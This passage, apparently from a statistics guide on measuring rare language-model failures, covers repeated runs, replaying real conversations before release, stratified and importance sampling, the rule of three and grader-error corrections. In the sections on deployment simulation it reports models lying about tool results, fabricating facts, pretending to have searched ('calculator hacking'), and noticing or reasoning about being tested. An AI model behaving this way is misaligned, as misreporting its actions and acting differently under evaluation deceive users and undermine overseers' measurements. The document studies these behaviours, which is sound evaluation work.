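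Some outputs belong in both the hallucination and degeneration counts. In one run, Gemma's list of constellations was mostly correct for the first 47 entries and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. Volans is a real constellation, but nearly all of those entries are wrong.

Li and Liu's result also shows that degeneration rates depend on the choice of inputs as much as hallucination rates do. They think the model got stuck on the synthetic inputs because these closely resembled its training data. If the model got stuck on all 160 of them and on none of the real excerpts, its rate on the full test would be 67%, yet a company that used it only on real reports would rarely see the problem. Repeating the test would not have revealed this, because Li and Liu used greedy decoding.

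### Why ten runs are not ten independent tests

Suppose a tester samples 200 questions from the library's log and runs each ten times. She learns less about the workload from these 2,000 results than she would from running 2,000 different questions once each, for the same reason that two answers from one dialogue are less informative than two from different dialogues.

Here ρ is the correlation between runs on the same question. In the uneven workload, a random question has a 1% chance of failing, but a question that has just failed has a 10% chance of failing again. The correlation is

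ρ = (0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 1/11.

In the very uneven workload, the chance of another failure after a first is 50.5%, so ρ is 0.5. In the even workload, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next run fails, so ρ is zero.

The correction for dialogues works here too, with *R* runs per question in place of *m* answers per dialogue. Statisticians call the number to divide by the design effect:

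1 + (*R* − 1)ρ.

For 200 questions run ten times each, the three workloads give very different values.

| Workload | ρ | Design effect | 2,000 runs are worth | Approximate 95% margin on a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | ±0.4 points |
| uneven | 1/11 | 1.8 | 1,100 | ±0.6 points |
| very uneven | 0.5 | 5.5 | 364 | ±1.0 points |

A tester who ignored the correlation would report the first margin in all three cases. More runs would help little, because as *R* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by ρ. In the very uneven workload, even a million runs on her 200 questions would give no more information than 400 independent answers. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, ρ is 1 and extra runs add nothing.

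The effect is large in the Gemma results, where one request failed in seven of its eight runs and the other seven requests never failed. The usual estimate of ρ is then about 0.86, so the 64 runs give about as much information as nine independent ones, hardly more than the number of requests.

Lazaridis and colleagues took this into account when they tested a repair. They changed a few of the models' internal weights to stop the loops, then ran the original and repaired versions on six new requests, four of which were rewordings of old ones. For one model, loops fell from 18 of 96 runs to 2 of 96, a drop of 16.7 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent, they estimated that the true drop was between 8.3 and 25 points. When they allowed for the possibility that another six requests would give different results, the range widened to between a 2-point increase and a 49-point drop.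 The repair clearly worked on those six requests, but six are too few to show how well it would work on others.

The same study shows that repeating a few inputs many times can make a fix look more effective than it is. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of a single artificial neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 runs that the researchers had used to choose that neuron. On the new requests, it only reduced loops from six to four in 96 runs, and three of those four occurred in runs where the original model had not looped.

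How to divide a budget between inputs and runs depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate the workload rate, she should usually run many different questions once each. Repeats are worthwhile if a new input is expensive, for instance because someone must transcribe a page by hand before a program can check the model's version. If preparing an input costs *c* times as much as one run, the most economical number of runs per input is about

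√(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ).

When an input costs as much as 20 runs, this comes to about 14 runs in the uneven workload and 4 or 5 in the very uneven one. She won't know ρ in advance, but she can estimate it by running a few hundred inputs twice, if enough of them fail. She needs repeated runs to find out which inputs fail every time, whatever the runs cost, but she can save money by repeating only the inputs that failed the first time. She should leave those extra runs out of the workload rate, because she chose their inputs for having failed.

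## Can a score on known failures be turned into a rate for ordinary use?

Suppose the library's chatbot gets 10% of the questions in its folder wrong on a fresh run. The staff can't work out its workload rate from that score. The same score could come from a chatbot with a workload rate of 1% whose failures follow the uneven pattern, or from one with a 10% chance of failing on every question. If the folder contains all the chatbot's failures from one pass through the traffic, the workload rate can't be higher than 10%, but it could be anything lower.

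To turn the score into a rate, the staff need information that the folder doesn't contain. They could compare past scores with past hallucination rates in ordinary use, or test the chatbot on real conversations. They could also collect their cases differently, so that they know each case's chance of being selected.

### Fitting past scores to past rates

A company that has released several models may know each one's score on a failure set and its error rate in use. It can fit a line through these pairs and use it to estimate a new model's error rate from its score. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026). They used Challenging Prompts, a group of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These tests are a failure set because they consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

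The researchers fitted a separate line for each of nine kinds of disallowed content. With *x* for the share of unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts and *q* for the rate of such replies in production,

log *q* = α log *x* + β.

They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used the fitted lines to predict GPT-5.4's production rates from its test scores. A single conversion factor would not have worked, because GPT-5.2's unsafe rate was about 44 times as high on the test as in production for sexual content and about 940 times as high for self-harm.

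In seven of the nine categories, the prediction was within a factor of about 2.1 of the rate OpenAI later measured. But even some of these lines make little sense, as the figures for sexual content show.

| Model | Unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies in production, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 |

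Among the first three models, a worse test score went with a lower production rate, so the fitted line slopes downwards. It predicted a rate of 53.9 for GPT-5.4, about half the real one. With only three points and two parameters to estimate, one unusual model can tilt the line.

The two largest errors came from scores of zero. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the fit predicted a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. On extremism, all four models scored zero, so the test couldn't show which would do worse in production, where their rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6.

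More past models would make the lines steadier, but the method would still depend on the relationship between score and rate staying the same for the next model. Developers can change that relationship by training on known failures. For example, after the library's staff corrected every answer in their folder, a line fitted to earlier versions of the chatbot would have predicted a much larger improvement than visitors got.

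### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues mainly used Challenging Prompts as a comparison for another method, deployment simulation, which needs no failure set. It replays real conversations with the new model in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
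3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate among the replies as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were misaligned actions, such as lying about a tool's results.

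The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

Replay was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. The comparison covers nine categories over three releases, or 27 changes. In 13 of these, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the score stayed at zero and so gave no direction.

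A developer can't know before a release which rates are about to change that much. Across all 27 changes, replay got the direction right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times, a much smaller lead.

Replay also estimated GPT-5.4's production rate better than Challenging Prompts did in six of the nine categories. The April forecasts had been better in eight, but the researchers then corrected a mistake in their Challenging Prompts estimates, which improved them. Replay's remaining advantage is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047, where *p* is the chance of a result at least this favourable if neither method were better). The researchers don't treat this advantage as a confirmed finding because they made the correction after seeing the results.

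### A simpler forecast that did as well

A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Over all 20 categories, replay was no more accurate on average than this assumption. It was closer in 11 and further off in nine. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
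| lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Using replay, OpenAI correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

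Many of the rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good forecast for those categories. Replay came closer than the old rate to the new model's rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer could reasonably use replay as a warning of large changes, but should check a surprising forecast before acting on it.

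To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors remained. If the simulation had matched production perfectly, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

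Tool responses are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate test on coding sessions, the researchers had another model simulate these responses. A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time at first. Once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code and past tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

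Replay also cannot reliably measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replayed messages would contain one case on average, and often none.

### Misbehaviour is not the same as factual error

None of the 20 categories measures general factual error. The closest is fabricated facts, which Williams and colleagues define as presenting information as true after indicating in the written reasoning that it isn't. GPT-5.4's rate in this category, 322 per 100,000 or 0.3%, is therefore not its hallucination rate and can't be compared with the share of gpt-5-thinking's responses that contained a major factual error.

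OpenAI says that replay could estimate any property of a model in use. To measure factual errors, a tester would have to replace the misbehaviour grader with one that checks claims. She would need fewer conversations, since factual errors are more common than most of these misbehaviours. But the accuracy of a model that searches the web may depend on which pages it finds, so the simulation would need realistic search results.

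A matching forecast also wouldn't prove that the rate is right. The researchers used the same grader before and after the release, so a grader that missed half of all fabrications could miss them both times, and the forecast would still look accurate. A tester would have to check the grader separately to find the true rate.

OpenAI was also studying its own method on its own models, using private conversations that outsiders can't examine. The researchers did publish the registered forecasts and the corrections that weakened their results. Another company would have to repeat the study to show that replay works as well on its own models.

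### Can a model tell that it is in a replay?

A replay could give a misleading forecast if the model recognized it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of traditional tests. The real conversations it misjudged mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

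A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how someone would monitor or score its behaviour. They found such reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of the traditional tests, depending on the group.

Replayed conversations thus look much more like ordinary use than exam questions or artificial scenarios do. But a simpler explanation for why replay beat Challenging Prompts is that Challenging Prompts contain the failures of earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage and leaves out new kinds of failure. Similarity to ordinary use may not explain the result, because Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, and the researchers did not include them in the comparison with ordinary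 use.

Calculator hacking, a new kind of failure, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no collection of earlier failures could have contained it. The researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but it's only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can instead replay conversations from WildChat, the public log. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations and three models. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an average error would put the forecast at about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and at about 18 or 6 with the ChatGPT conversations.

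That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but often not to rank two similar models. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The errors were much larger in six categories that they associate with models doing long tasks with tools. Those six include two that matter for hallucination, fabricated facts and presenting uncertain information as certain.

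WildChat's age and content probably explain part of this. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots for simpler tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A model has little chance to get a fact wrong when it answers a greeting, so too many greetings would lower the measured hallucination rate.

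Outside researchers would also face difficulties that OpenAI's staff did not. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety software as in production, which an outsider may not have. Outside graders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and without it the forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times less accurate. OpenAI also checked the forecasts against production traffic, which an outsider couldn't do.

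### Sampling suspect cases more heavily

A tester with access to real traffic can find errors faster by concentrating on suspicious answers, as long as she also checks some of the others and corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a million answers a month, and an automatic detector flags 2% of them as possibly wrong. She grades 1,000 randomly chosen flagged answers and 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones.

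| Answers | Share of traffic | Graded | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 2% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| unflagged | 98% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

Among the graded answers, 202 of 2,000 are wrong, or 10.1%. As with the library's local-history questions, she has to correct for the extra cases, here by weighting each error rate by its group's share of the traffic:

workload rate = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00596, or about 0.60%.

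Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.02² × 0.2 × 0.8/1,000 + 0.98² × 0.002 × 0.998/1,000) = 0.0014,

or 0.14 percentage points. The unflagged answers account for about 97% of the variance (the quantity under the square root), even though they produced only two of the 202 errors. Each error found among the flagged answers stands for 20 errors in the month's traffic, while each one found among the unflagged answers stands for 980. If she had happened to find three unflagged errors instead of two, her estimate would have risen from 0.60% to 0.69%.

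Two errors are also too few for the standard error to describe the uncertainty well. An exact 95% interval for the unflagged error rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. Even if the flagged rate were exactly 20%, the workload rate could be anywhere from 0.42% to 1.1%.

The tester gains less from the detector than the 200 errors suggest. If she had graded 2,000 answers picked at random from all the traffic, the standard error would have been about 0.17 points, not much worse than 0.14. She would do better to grade more unflagged answers. The best split gives each group a number of cases proportional to

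share of traffic × √(*r*(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the group's error rate. Here that means about 300 flagged and 1,700 unflagged answers, which lowers the standard error to 0.12 points. To get the same precision from a purely random sample, she would have to grade about 4,400 answers.

She doesn't know the two error rates beforehand, but she can estimate them from a small first round. The gain also depends on the detector, which here misses about a third of all errors. A detector that missed fewer would leave less uncertainty in the unflagged group.

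### Why the folder can't be weighted back

The correction works because the tester knows how likely each answer was to enter her sample. An error with selection probability π counts as 1/π errors in the traffic. Each error in the library's folder also had a selection probability, but nobody knows what it was.

Suppose the folder gained 100 wrong answers in a month when visitors asked 40,000 questions. If half of the chatbot's errors end up in the folder, the chatbot made 200 errors and its workload rate is 0.5%. If only one in 20 does, it made 2,000 errors and the rate is 5%. The folder would look the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which rate is correct.

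The staff could find out what share of errors reaches the folder by grading a random sample of answers and checking which of the wrong ones visitors had reported. But that sample would already give them the workload rate, so they would no longer need to convert the folder's score. And if visitors can't recognize some kind of error, it will never enter the folder, so weighting the reported errors can't account for it.

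Datasets from machine translation research show the difference between collected failures and ordinary use. Hallucinations are rare in good translation systems, so a random sample would contain very few. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had a system translate about 1.3 million German sentences into English and used several detectors to find suspicious translations. For each detector, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 from roughly the worst 5,000.

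Professional translators found hallucinations in 294 of the 3,415 selected translations, or 9%. Earlier studies had reported rates of 0.2% to 2%. The 9% covers only translations that a detector had picked out, so it doesn't mean that this system was worse. If the 250 translations taken from one detector's 5,000 flags were drawn at random, each represents 20, and the data can show how often that detector's flags are right. But Guerreiro and colleagues don't describe any sample of unflagged translations, so we can conclude from the 294 cases only that the system hallucinated on at least 0.02% of the sentences.

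*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) collects hallucinations in 18 translation directions, such as English to Arabic. By the paper's count, the researchers picked 747 of the 2,865 translations uniformly at random. For the rest, they took the translations that detectors scored worst and sampled others with a higher chance if detectors scored them badly. The published data record which method selected each translation, so a researcher can estimate a rate from the uniform sample alone. Adding the translations sampled with unequal chances would require knowing the exact chance of each.

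Even the uniform part is small, with 39 to 51 translations per direction. If a system hallucinated on 1% of sentences, the expected number of cases in each direction would be less than one. The source texts also came from a standard test collection and website comments, not from users' translation requests, so a correctly weighted rate would describe those texts and might not hold for the system's users.

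### Making rare failures more common

Reweighting can also help estimate how often a model fails on one particular input. If the model fails on 0.1% of runs, a tester should expect only one failure in 1,000 runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of runs needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it fails more often, collect outputs from the altered model, and reweight them to correct for the alteration.

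For *k* outputs from the altered model, the estimate is

*p* ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if output *x* is a failure and 0 otherwise, *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the altered model's. Suppose the altered model fails in 40% of runs and the original in 0.1%, and every failure is 400 times as likely from the altered model. In 500 runs, the altered model produces about 200 failures, each of which counts as 1/400 of a failure. The total is 0.5 in 500, or 0.1%. Running the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no failure at all.

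The altered model must be able to produce every output the original can. Otherwise, some of the original's failures would never appear, and no weight could correct for their absence. Angell and colleagues meet this condition by mixing the altered model with the original.

Their estimates of harmful output matched those from ordinary repeated runs but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tried the method on hallucination, with two small open models and 20 questions that invite invented answers. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for every number of runs tested, and its advantage was larger when failures were rarer.

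A precise *p* for one input doesn't give the failure rate for a whole workload. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without changing their meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. To estimate a workload rate, a tester would need *p* for a representative sample of inputs. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating failure rates on realistic prompts as future work. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have for commercial models.

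Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply importance sampling to the inputs instead. They draw more of the inputs that are likely to cause a rare output, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. They tested this on single-token outputs and artificial inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest failure probabilities in a sample of prompts to forecast the highest that a model will reach after release. This helps in planning against disasters, but a workload rate is an average, and the worst prompts may contribute little to it.

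In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use stages to estimate the small probability that a model's output degenerates into repetition. They generate random prompts, keep the ones with the most repetitive outputs, make variations on those, and repeat. The overall probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If 10% of prompts pass the first stage, 10% of the next set pass the second, and 30% of the last set reach the target level of repetition, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method can work with as few as 200 outputs and needs no access to the model's weights.

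But the prompts are strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure selects, not requests from users. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates change considerably with the procedure's settings, and they warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

### Using known failures to choose the sample

Known failures can still make an estimate of the rate in ordinary use more precise if a tester uses them to choose which conversations to sample. Williams and colleagues suggest combining replay with heavier sampling of conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling, though they haven't tested this.

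The library's staff could do something similar with their folder. If it contains many questions about public holidays, they could grade one in ten of all the holiday questions in the log and one in 100 of the rest, then count each error on a holiday question as 10 errors and each other error as 100. If holiday questions turn out to be no riskier than others, the estimate will be less precise but still unbiased, because the staff chose the sampling rates themselves.

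## How many error-free trials support a claim of near zero?

Suppose the library's tester picks 300 questions at random from the log, checks the chatbot's answers and finds no errors. Her best estimate of the workload rate is 0%, but a chatbot that gets 0.1% of questions wrong would pass the same test 74% of the time. One that gets 2% wrong would pass only 0.2% of the time, so she can safely rule that rate out. The highest rate she can't rule out is the upper bound, and it depends on how many trials she ran.

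### The rule of three

If the trials are independent and the true error rate is *r*, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *r* the logarithm of 1 − *r* is about −*r*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 300 trials, the exact bound is 0.99% and 3/*n* gives 1%. Even for 20 trials, the two are close, at 14% and 15%.

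| Claim at 95% confidence | Error-free trials needed | Checking time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| below 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| below 0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

The shortcut is known in medicine as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on how many patients each series included. They add that a higher bound from a small series doesn't mean the operation was more dangerous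 there.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% meets the claim "below 1%", but it would answer 300 questions without an error only 22% of the time. A tester who expects a few errors should plan a test that allows them and uses a larger sample.

### When a few answers are wrong

Exact intervals, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extend the same reasoning to samples that contain errors. The upper end of a 95% interval is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

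The smaller DharmaOCR model degenerated on one page in 496, or 0.20%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.005% to 1.1%. The larger model degenerated on two pages, with an interval of about 0.05% to 1.5%. The published rates differ by a factor of two, but the test can't show which model degenerates less often.

A claim that a rate is below some value needs only an upper limit, so the whole 5% chance of error can go there, as it does in the rule of three. Standard software usually splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% after 300 error-free trials instead of 1%. With the whole 5% assigned to the upper limit, the sample sizes are roughly as follows.

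| Errors found | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Trials needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass the test that allows up to five errors in 1,050 questions about 57% of the time, compared with 22% for the test that allows no errors in 300. The tester has to choose the sample size in advance, because the bound no longer has 95% confidence if she keeps adding questions until the result looks good enough.

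The usual formula for the margin of error uses a normal approximation that is inaccurate near zero. If the tester finds no errors in 300 answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never makes errors. If she finds two errors in 1,000 answers, the formula gives an interval from −0.08% to 0.48%, while the exact interval is from 0.02% to 0.72%. The approximate interval includes negative rates, which are impossible, and excludes some plausible higher rates.

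Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged people who test language models to report error bars and based his recommendations on this approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that the approximation works for tests with thousands of questions but not for small ones. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

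The shortfall is larger when errors are rare. If the true rate is 0.5% and the tester checks 300 answers, she finds no errors 22% of the time. When that happens, the approximate interval shrinks to zero and misses the true rate, so overall it contains the true rate only about 78% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects the approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a prior (how plausible each rate was before the test). They consider exact intervals wider than necessary. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) also recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, or a Bayesian interval with the standard Jeffreys prior. For a claim of near-zero error, an exact interval is worth the extra width because, with independent trials, it contains the true rate at least as often as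 its stated confidence level.

The choice of prior matters most when there are no errors. After 300 error-free trials, a prior that treats all error rates as equally plausible gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the rate, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.64%. Both priors are supposed to represent knowing nothing in advance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out this kind of conflict and argues for a prior that uses what people know.

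It also warns against using upper bounds as cautious estimates in later calculations. Suppose one chatbot makes no errors on 300 questions and another makes 24 errors on 3,000, a rate of 0.8%. A manager who used the first chatbot's upper bound of 1% as its error rate would choose the second, although the evidence slightly favours the first.

### Clean runs on the same inputs

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and runs on the same input may not be independent. Suppose a tester runs each of 200 randomly chosen questions ten times and finds no errors in the 2,000 outputs. If all 2,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the ten runs on each question always gave the same result, she would have only 200 independent results, and the bound would be 3/200, or 1.5%.

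When some runs fail, she can estimate how strongly runs on the same question agree and calculate the design effect. When none fail, all 2,000 results are the same, so she can't tell whether failures would cluster on a few questions or spread evenly over all of them. Miller recommends a standard error that allows for related questions, but it is also zero when there are no errors.

The cautious bound uses the 200 questions and holds however the failures are distributed. A question with failure probability *p* produces no errors in ten runs with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is at most 1 − *p*. The average of this probability over all questions is therefore at most 1 − μ, where μ is the workload rate. The chance that all 200 questions produce no errors is at most (1 − μ)²⁰⁰, which is below 5% if μ is above 1.5%.

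Using 2,000 as the number of trials can lead to a badly wrong claim. If a chatbot always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest, its workload error rate is 1%. But 13% of the time, a random sample of 200 questions would include none that it fails. All 2,000 outputs would then be error-free, and the tester would report an error rate below 0.15%.

Runs on different questions can also be related, for instance if several questions depend on the same web page. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study how to assess software when one failure makes another more likely. Their model has separate unknowns for the probability that a run fails and the probability that it fails right after another failure. A tester who sees no failures can't estimate the second probability from the test, so she has to assume something about it or use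 evidence from elsewhere.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, the tester has judged every answer correctly. Suppose instead that an automated grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct answers. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 answers contains about 50 errors. The grader flags about 40 of them, along with about 199 of the 9,950 correct answers. The measured error rate is therefore about 2.4%, almost five times the true rate.

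Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader flags a share *F* of all outputs, catches a share *s* of the errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct outputs, then

true error rate = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0239 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%. But the tester has to estimate *s* and *f* from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both people and the grader have judged.

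*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and calibration sets. Suppose the grader caught 80 of 100 known errors and wrongly flagged 10 of 500 correct outputs. The paper's variance formula gives the corrected rate of 0.5% a margin of about ±1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anything from 0 to about 2.1%.

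About 94% of the variance comes from the 500 correct outputs. If the grader had flagged 7 of them instead of 10, the corrected rate would have been 1.3%. If it had flagged 13, the rate would have been negative, and the tester would have had to report zero. Having the grader judge more outputs would barely narrow the margin. To narrow it to ±0.25 points, people would have to check about 20,000 correct outputs for the calibration set. They could get the same margin without a grader by checking about 3,100 randomly chosen outputs.

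Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the calibration set between correct and incorrect outputs. For this grader, the best division is about 70 correct outputs for every incorrect one. A calibration set with equal numbers of each, as in many detector tests, would waste most of the labelling effort.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On the calibration set, the model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The exact 95% interval for the wrongly flagged share runs from about 0.7% to 9%, far too wide to measure an error rate of 0.5%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals by repeatedly simulating new calibration results and resampling whole papers. They note that their correction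 assumes the model is equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs.

That assumption is questionable for hallucinations, because a grader may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. The correction still works if the calibration set contains a larger share of errors than real traffic, as long as *s* and *f* are the same in both. Lee and colleagues found that some other methods can be more precise but give biased results when the calibration set differs from real traffic.

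*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) repeats a warning from epidemiology against applying the Rogan-Gladen correction indiscriminately. The correction multiplies the variance by 1/*J*², where *J* is *s* − *f*. With *J* at 0.78, the multiplier is 1.6. A grader that caught half of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs would have a *J* of 0.4 and a multiplier of about 6.

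When errors are rare, people can often get a much more precise estimate by reading the flagged outputs. In the example, they would read 239 outputs and confirm 40 errors. Dividing 40 by 0.8 to allow for missed errors gives 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 0.5%. The margin of error falls to about ±0.16 percentage points, a tenth of what it was and almost as small as if people had read all 10,000 outputs. The estimate still depends on the 80% figure being right for the kinds of error the chatbot makes.

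Missed errors also loosen the bound after a clean test. If the grader catches a share *s* of errors, *n* trials without a confirmed error show only that the rate of catchable errors is below 3/*n*. The bound on all errors is

3 / (*n* × *s*).

With 3,000 error-free trials and a grader that catches 80% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and the tester would need 3,750 clean trials to claim "below 0.1%". If the 80% figure came from only ten known errors, of which the grader caught eight, the true share of errors it catches could be as low as about 49%. The bound would then be about 0.2%, with a guaranteed confidence of only 90%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

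False alarms raise the error count, so they can't explain a count of zero. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs would flag about 60 of 3,000 correct outputs, so a report of no errors should mean that people read those flags and dismissed them all. If the grader flagged nothing, it probably wasn't working as it did during calibration.

### Clean results on known failures

Suppose the staff give the chatbot the right answer to every question in the library's folder, then run those questions 3,000 times without an error. By the rule of three, this supports an error rate below 0.1% on the folder's questions, but not on the whole workload. In the earlier example, the chatbot still got 1.7% of visitors' questions wrong after this fix, and more error-free runs on the folder wouldn't change that.

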